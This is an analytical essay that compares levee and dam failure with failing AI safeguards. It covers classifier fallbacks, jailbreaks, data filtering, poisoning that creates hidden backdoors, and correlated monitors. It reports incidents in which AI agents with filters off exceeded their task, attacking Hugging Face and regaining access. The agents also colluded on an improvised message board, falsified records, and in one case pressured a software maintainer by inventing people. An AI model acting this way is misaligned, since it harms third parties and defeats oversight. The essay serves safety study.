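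The Corps set up a levee safety centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi, the following year. Corps districts can ask the centre for advice but don't have to, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Levee Safety Technical Center of Expertise Establishment* (2026). An American engineer who wants detailed instructions for a low stretch therefore still has to turn to an expired document, though its hydraulics are as sound as they were in 2019.

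### Four properties of a less harmful failure

A failure does less harm if its location is known in advance, it develops slowly, a warning reaches people before the water, and only a limited volume of water can get through. A failure can have some of these properties without the others, as the floodway and Derna show.

| Property | How it reduces harm | New Madrid Floodway, 2011 | Derna, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
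| Known place | Planners can keep the land empty and map one flood instead of many | Yes, since 1928 | Yes, but a city of 120,000 lay in the path |
| Slow onset | The water has less force, and people have longer to react | No, explosives opened the gap at once | No, the dams collapsed |
| Warning | People can leave | Yes, after days of public dispute | Inadequate |
| Limited volume | The water stays shallower or covers less land | Partly, because a second levee confined it | No, both reservoirs emptied |

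A slow failure gives warning only if someone notices it. Teton Dam failed over several hours, which helped because people at the dam were watching. A slow leak at night with nobody on the levee would give no warning. Knowing where a levee will give way makes warning easier, since a sensor or a guard at the low stretch can report the first water over the top.

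## Testing whether an AI safeguard can make failure worse

Engineers work out how much harm a levee breach adds by comparing the same flood with and without the levee. Testing an AI safeguard also requires a baseline, and there are several possible ones, because a company that couldn't build a good enough filter might release its model anyway, release a weaker one or release nothing.

### Three baselines

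Suppose a company builds a strong model and releases it with a filter. When the filter catches a harmful request, the company's weaker model answers instead. People make 1,000 harmful requests in a year, and the filter misses one in 100. On an invented scale, an answer from the strong model leads to 10 points of harm and an answer from the weaker model leads to 2. Without either model, the same person would use search engines or another company's products and do 1 point of harm.

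| What the company does | Harm per request | Total harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the strong model with no filter | 10 | 10,000 |
| Releases the strong model with the filter | 10 for the 10 requests it misses, 2 for the other 990 | 2,080 |
| Releases only the weaker model | 2 | 2,000 |
| Releases neither | 1 | 1,000 |

Each time the filter fails, the harm is 10 points, the same as with no filter. That is five times the harm with the weaker model and ten times the harm with neither model. The filter cuts the year's harm by 79% compared with the first row, but the total is slightly higher than if the company had released only the weaker model.

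### A failed filter does not raise the water

The levee analogy doesn't hold for many AI safeguards when they are compared with the first baseline, the same model without the safeguard. A levee raises the river, so a breach can release a worse flood than the one the levee was built to stop. An output filter doesn't change the model, so when the filter fails, the user gets at most what the model could already do.

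Refusal training probably works the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise reports that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. This makes refusal training easy to break, but it also means that breaking it only exposes abilities the model already had.

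Anthropic's risk calculation, which assumes that a safeguard leaves somewhere between none and all of the harm unmitigated, is therefore correct for this baseline. A filter that misses half of all harmful requests still leaves people better off than no filter. If staff trusted the filter and dropped other precautions, its failure could leave people worse off than having no filter, but showing this would require evidence about how the staff behave.

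The analogy with levees and dams is more likely to hold where a safeguard changes which model the company releases, changes what the model learns, or leaves many services exposed on the same day.

### When the safeguard is the reason for the release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On 9 June it decided they were, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with the safeguards in place, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted.

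Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). At launch, when a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

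Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched with these classifiers blocking almost all biology questions because the alternative was to delay general access to the stronger model by weeks or months. People would have kept using Opus 4.8 in the meantime, so the second baseline is the right one for this release.

Fable 5's classifiers are more like a dam than a levee. A dam creates the reservoir that its failure releases, and the classifiers similarly let Anthropic put a more dangerous capability within the public's reach. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning help they could not find anywhere else.

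The added harm from a release of this kind is

N × f × (s − w)

where N is the number of harmful requests, f is the share that get past the safeguards, s is the harm from the stronger model's answer and w is the harm from the weaker one's. In the table, this is 1,000 × 0.01 × (10 − 2), or 80 points, which is the difference between the second and third rows.

The result can't be negative while s is larger than w. A levee can make up for its rare, severe failures by preventing ordinary floods, as the break-even rule requires. A safeguard with a fallback can't do this, because the people whose requests it catches can still use the weaker model, so its failures add to the harm that would have happened anyway. Any case for the release has to rest on benefits the formula leaves out, such as medical research or defenders finding software flaws before attackers do. The restricted release of Mythos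 5 already gives defenders some of this benefit without making the model available to everyone.

The formula assumes that the same people make the same requests whichever model is available. A stronger model might attract more attackers, which would add to the harm. But if Fable 5's safeguards were much harder to get past than Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic withdrew the older model, releasing Fable 5 could lower the total harm.

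### The June bypass

Fable 5's first reported failure is the best evidence against this worry. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In the formula's terms, s equalled w, so the failure added nothing to what people could already do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued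 that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

The finding is reassuring about the Amazon bypass, though the comparison is the developer's own, but it is much weaker evidence about a serious failure. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A minor jailbreak, or method of getting past the safeguards, unlocks only requests in this safety margin, and the company classifies all the reported Fable 5 jailbreaks as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them and would expose the full gap between the two models.

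Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. An outside bug bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. This evidence suggests that severe failures are rare, but it doesn't show how bad one would be.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

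| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes the user far beyond existing tools, including weaker models |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try with little skill |
| Discoverability | People can easily find the technique online |

The first two criteria describe how much an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. The capability gain criterion compares the jailbroken model with what the attacker could use instead. A developer needs this comparison when it releases a model because of its safeguards.

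That baseline changes as openly downloadable models improve. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) puts them only six to twelve months behind the best closed models. A jailbreak that scores high today may score low a year later, because attackers will have other tools that do the same things.

The June failure also interrupted access, which the comparison of models leaves out. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that global access to Fable 5 had returned. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company thinks a narrow jailbreak should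 not have led to a recall. But a release that depends on a safeguard is easily interrupted when people lose confidence in the safeguard.

The analogy therefore holds for Fable 5 in one respect. Its safeguards allowed a more capable model to be released to the public, so if they failed completely, it could do more harm than the weaker model would have done. No failure on that scale has come to light. The argument doesn't carry over to a model that a company would have released even without safeguards, because the first baseline then applies.

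### Removing the knowledge instead

Developers can also limit the harm from a failed safeguard by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological threats before training. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so a developer has to assume that somebody will remove any filter placed on the model.

Their stricter method removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the main training documents. For the final stage of training, a milder version sent flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) on filtered text and compared them with one trained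 on unfiltered text.

The filtered models did about as well as chance on questions standing in for dangerous biology when the test gave no answer choices to compare. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the material that had been filtered out. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

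Filtering a model's training data is like shrinking the reservoir behind a dam. If a user gets past every other safeguard, the model still lacks the information to answer, so the failure is less severe, however often it happens.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but their models were tiny compared with the ones companies sell.

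Filtered models can still use information they never learned if it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract before answering. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped this. No defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who already has the right text needs the model less, so this failure probably adds less risk than it first appears to.

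The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker would not need much equipment to run a longer one. Good data would be harder to obtain. The datasets and tests for the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000.

Filtering may also remove too much of a model's usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all text with both good and harmful uses would severely weaken models for science, medicine and security, and that dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless material. Anthropic's test of Fable 5's underlying model offers some support. The model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for the task. It is unknown whether it would still do so if biology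 text had been thoroughly removed from its training data.

For a closed model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer trains the model without the dangerous knowledge and connects it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would then get little dangerous knowledge from it. Filtering has the best evidence of making failure milder among the approaches in this section, but only for factual knowledge in small models. It doesn't seem to work for tendencies such as producing abusive text.

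### Clean data that creates a hidden backdoor

The visible leaks at Teton Dam gave people time to warn the towns below. A repair that hid the leaks without strengthening the dam would have made the collapse deadlier. Some measures meant to make AI training safer could similarly hide signs of a problem without fixing it.

The danger here is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that teach a model unwanted behaviour. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they don't include the trigger.

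Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users or for nobody by name. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German in 72% of cases when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

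In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so training doesn't show which of them goes with German. The clean data contains the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that the model learns to show when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

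Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The factor q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match except for the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. The team sets them at 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. This is close to the 72% in the experiment, but only because the team chose suitable constants.

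Speaking German is harmless, so the team also tried a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers ask the model for bad behaviour during training so that it links the behaviour to the request and behaves well when the request is absent. In the poisoned examples, a model told to care only about passing exploited the way its work was graded. In the clean examples, a model given an ordinary instruction answered honestly. The next table gives the share of answers to unrelated questions that were harmful or otherwise misaligned.

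| Training data | With the cheating instruction | With the ordinary instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.3% | about the same |
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% | about the same |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

An inspector would find nothing unusual by testing the mixed model with ordinary instructions, and very little by training a model on the poisoned examples alone to see whether they were dangerous. In another of the team's experiments, training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. After the team added a trigger and general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger, which made the model look safer and the misalignment harder to detect.

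The same poisoned examples do more harm with the clean data than without it. This is the closest match to a levee, because it holds even against the first baseline. A related worry is that a model trained against its own monitors could learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour.

Clarke and colleagues tested only a small image classifier and two small language models, with poisoned data they had made themselves, so the evidence is still far from showing what would happen in a commercial model. The rise from 6.7% to 15.7% is modest, and the figures are the highest each run reached during training. When the team removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. Clean data on unrelated subjects had a weaker effect or none. With a simpler training algorithm, the German backdoor never formed.

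Inspectors who vary their prompts might also notice the effect. A new instruction that resembled the cheating one but didn't mention cheating still drew misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% from the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal the data's source before mixing it, though they haven't tested this. Their results are good evidence that a measure meant to dilute bad data can make a hidden failure worse, but weak evidence about how often this happens in practice. Developers have reason to test the finished mixture as well as its parts.

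### One safeguard behind many services

Many companies build their products on the same few AI models, so one flaw can expose all of them at once. Suppose 100 equally large services each have a safeguard that fails on one day in 100. If the safeguards fail independently, one service is exposed on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 services share one safeguard, they are all exposed together on one day in 100, and none are exposed on the other 99.

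The average number of exposed services is the same whether the services share one safeguard or have separate ones, but the worst day is far worse with the shared safeguard. Whether sharing also does more total harm depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it might if security teams can help one victim quickly but not 100 at once. Compared with no safeguards, the shared one leaves people better off on 99 days and no worse off on the hundredth.

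Using several suppliers may not solve the problem. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the risk from one widely adopted model from the risk that several models fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the second risk across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them.

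Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Unlike the previous two studies, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards. These were checks on the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each check decides whether to allow an action, such as deleting a database. Four of the checks were AI models acting as judges, and one was a list of 174 fixed rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The test included 560 actions that the checks were supposed to block.

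| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge adds only about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together provide about 2.1 layers, which is within the margin of error of the 2 layers expected if they were fully independent.

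A more accurate check may therefore add less than a different kind of check. When Yang added more rules, the list alone missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but any three of the judges together would already have stopped the extra ones it caught. The study did not include attackers who adapt. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions of unfamiliar kinds even without an attacker. Yang also couldn't tell whether the judges made the same mistakes because they were similar or because some actions are hard to classify.

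Engineers met the same problem long before AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The paper argues that using similar AI models to write, defend and test software repeats the experiment under worse conditions.

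Most of this evidence concerns how often protections fail together. There is much less evidence that a joint failure does disproportionate harm. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) suggests how it could. In its simulated financial markets, AI agents that make similar errors all act on the same market, so their errors can compound over time. A safeguard that failed across many agents could have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have measured it.

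Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that relying on a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. Their best reply is that combining many different algorithms into one for everybody can perform at least as well as leaving each user with a different one. Yang's results support part of this, since a shared safeguard made of rules and a judge would miss far less than one made of two judges. But a combined safeguard can still fail everywhere at once if a common setting or software flaw disables all its parts. In July 2026, one flaw let several OpenAI models out of the same test environment.

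A shared safeguard is also quicker to repair. Anthropic's new classifier closed the Amazon bypass for all its Fable 5 users at once, whereas 100 companies with separate safeguards would have needed 100 repairs. A service with few security staff might also build a much worse safeguard on its own. A shared safeguard can therefore be the better choice on average even though it makes the worst day worse, but a developer who reports only its average failure rate would not show how bad that day could be.

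## Estimating the harm when an AI safeguard fails

The worst harm a failure could cause has to be estimated separately from the failure rate. For a dam, analysts need the depth and speed of the water, the warning time and the number of people in the water's path. For an AI safeguard, an assessor needs to know what the model can do without it, how many harmful uses get through, how soon somebody notices and how quickly the developer can stop them. Some harm may continue after that.

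For people misusing a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a simple formula combines these quantities:

H = m × (D + C) × (s − w) + P

H is the harm from one failure, and m is the number of harmful requests that get through each day. D is the number of days before somebody notices, and C is the number of further days before the developer closes the gap. As in the earlier example of the strong and weak models, s − w is the extra harm from the stronger model's answer. P is any harm that continues after the developer closes the gap.

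The harm from a single safeguard failure can be estimated without knowing how often the safeguard fails. Suppose 50 harmful requests get through each day and each adds 8 points of harm. If the developer notices within a day and takes another day to repair the safeguard, the harm is 50 × 2 × 8, or 800 points. If noticing takes 14 days and the repair still takes one, the harm is 6,000 points. If somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can't close the gap, and the extra harm continues until freely available models can do the same things. If that takes six to twelve months, the total is roughly 70,000 to 150,000 points.

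### What a model can do with its safeguards off

Developers and government testers measure what a model can do without safeguards by switching off the filters and setting it hard tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two dangers in cybersecurity, "uplift", in which the model helps a person attack, and "autonomy", in which it carries out the attack itself. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

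The team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested models available in January 2026. The models solved easy and medium challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Six months later, OpenAI's agents kept up a real intrusion for several days, so results like these can go out of date within months.

A model that fails a test might pass with different tools, more time or different instructions, so test results set only a lower bound on capability. Tests that run one copy of a model at a time can also miss what many copies can do together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that cooperating agents in the July incident reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

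Scores can also be too high. The agents in that incident were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Before July, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If they are right, models must have passed some tasks by other routes. OpenAI's grader would not have caught this, because it checked only the flag, not how the model got it. An assessor therefore needs to read some of the transcripts too.

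### How much a model helps a novice

A novice-uplift study measures how much a model helps people with little training. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with a model or with only the internet, then compare the results, using the internet group as the baseline.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They gave 153 novices tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic code. About 5.2% of the people with a model completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (four people against five). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. From the pooled data, the team estimated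 that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the model reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

This range becomes very wide over a whole project. If the same ratio applied to each of five tasks, and success in one did not affect the next, a novice with a model would be 1.4⁵, or about 5, times as likely to complete all five as a novice without one. Using the ends of the range, the result could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 120 times. Only nine people finished the sequence, which is too few to narrow it.

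A smaller trial of written plans found a larger effect. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that people with only the internet averaged 25% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while people who also had the model with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. A good plan does not guarantee success in the laboratory, where Hong and colleagues found much less benefit.

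Both trials used models weaker than today's best, so they probably understate what current models add. They also leave out trained scientists and people who work at a problem for years. Neither trial can show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded, and an estimate of harm needs both numbers.

### The OpenAI incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows what capable agents did with their safeguards off. It happened during ExploitGym runs, for which OpenAI had disabled its usual filters to measure what its models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

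Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of linked servers. They went from a foothold on one machine to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour.

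The harm was small for an intrusion that reached so far. The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, although the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

The incident is good evidence of how far a failure can reach but weak evidence of how much harm it can do, partly because the agents had limited aims. Hugging Face inferred that they had come to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A criminal with the same access could have done far more damage. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

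It also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR had about 1,300 transcripts within its scope, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the original agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small-scale test.

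OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. METR also thinks the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Both suggest that such an attack is much less likely from a model on general release, but neither shows that it would be milder if the safeguards failed.

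### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

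In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm, and AISI (2026) repeated this in October. But it also judged that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that preventing it had depended on people being vigilant.

Ten runs without harm are weak evidence that harm is rare. If each run had a 26% chance of hurting somebody, all ten would still be harmless about one time in 20. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten runs are weaker evidence than ten separate trials would be.

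### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Recent incidents give some idea of D, the time before somebody notices.

| Failure | Time unnoticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | about 2 days | Hugging Face's own monitoring |
| The same intrusion, as seen by OpenAI | 8 days | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network |
| AISI's test | up to 3 days | An alert about unusual traffic leaving a test machine |
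| Claude model on the open internet during a test, January 2026 | about 7 months | Staff assembling records for METR |
| Anthropic's biological filters off for contractors | about 11 months | The company's later investigation |

The table is biased towards short delays, because it can include only failures that somebody eventually found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access but missed the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably miss a failure that left none.

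People can also notice a problem without recognising how serious it is, as some living below failing dams have done. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests after the alert of 19 July, almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

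OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the intrusion's average pace, agents would take about 80 actions in that time.

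A developer can measure D and C more directly than most other terms in the formula. It can stage a harmless failure without telling the staff on duty, then time how long they take to notice and respond. AISI responded well in July, when it stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Safeguards can also slow the response to an attack. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, their filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, but a victim without such a model might have lost more time.

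### How far a failure spreads

The formula treats m as constant, but harmful use can grow. Suppose one harmful request gets through on the first day and the number doubles daily. The total is 3 after two days and 1,023 after ten, so a delay five times as long lets through 341 times as many requests. The doubling can't continue indefinitely, because the number of attackers is limited, but it makes the first few days very important.

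Misbehaviour can spread quickly among AI agents. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and many faced the same sort of impossible task, so they might have misbehaved without encouraging each other.

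An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give agents tasks that allow cheating and measure how often each cheats when working alone. They would then show some agents a teammate's cheat that the grader had accepted, and show the others honest work. If the agents shown the cheat cheated more often than the others, the bad example would be the likely cause.

In a second version, the grader would reject the teammate's cheat, to test whether a filter that blocks one agent's bad action also stops others from copying it. Unless tests like these rule out copying, an assessor estimating how far a failure could spread should count all the agents that can see each other's work, including through channels that nobody intended them to use.

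Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a stranger, so the results of such an experiment might not carry over to severe harm. Although some agents did refuse to take part in July, and OpenAI reports that a few tried to stop others from moving private data, they did not stop the attack.

### What a developer can take back

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it, though this may take longer than expected. OpenAI began shutting down its test on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of research models. On 29 July, ten days after the shutdown began, it found and shut down one more version, even though the company held every copy.

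Shutting down a model doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found credentials from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and keys, but it could not erase what people had learned from a copied file. Similarly, for a biological threat, blocking a person's account would achieve little once they had learned what they needed from the model. These lasting effects make up P in the formula.

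Released weights are the extreme case because anyone can copy them, and the developer can't switch them off, add a filter later or see how people use them. Models with released weights accounted for about a third of all use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2025, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues.

A developer who plans to release weights therefore has to limit the harm beforehand. One way is to filter the training data, with mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models withstood long retraining on dangerous material. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering also worked for open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. An assessor should assume that somebody will do that training on a released model.

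### A short record compared with dam safety

Dam analysts can use the Bureau of Reclamation's data on 60 past floods and the hundreds of failures and near-failures that American states have recorded. Only a handful of AI incidents have a detailed public account, although The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

The number of past cases matters less than how much they vary in severity. Deaths from dam failures range from none to thousands, so analysts can fit a curve to them. The AI incidents described here all ended with little harm, so they resemble near-failures. Using them to predict a catastrophe means extrapolating far beyond the data, like estimating deaths in 3 m of water from floods a few centimetres deep.

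Evidence about AI failures also goes out of date faster than evidence about dam failures. Water behaves as it did when St. Francis Dam collapsed in 1928, so that collapse still helps predict later ones. An AI model two years from now may be able to do things that no model in the current record could.

Simulation can fill some of the gaps, as it does for floods. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July test in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A replay can show how often a model would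 attack, but not how much damage a successful attack would do.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to estimate the harm when an AI safeguard fails. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models, and that few people have applied established hazard analysis methods to these models.

### Estimates, bounds and judgements

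An assessor can measure some of these quantities, put a limit on others and only make a reasoned guess at the rest.

| Quantity | What an assessor can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a defined task with safeguards off | Estimate | Testers can repeat the task many times |
| Effect of a model on novices in a given task | Estimate, within a wide range | Trials are small and models change |
| Time to notice and stop a staged failure | Estimate | A developer can run drills |
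| Everything a model could do without safeguards | Lower bound | Better tools, more effort or more copies may reveal more |
| Time to notice a real failure | Lower bound | Some failures have never come to light |
| Chance that an unsafeguarded agent's attack does harm | Upper bound, and a loose one | There are few cases, and they are not independent |
| Number of people who would attempt an attack | Judgement | No test measures intentions |
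| Deaths or losses from a severe failure | Judgement | None of the documented incidents was severe |
| How long other models will lag behind | Judgement | It depends on what competitors release |

The judgements limit how precise any total can be. If the number of attackers could be 10 or 1,000, timing the response to the nearest minute does not narrow the estimate of harm.

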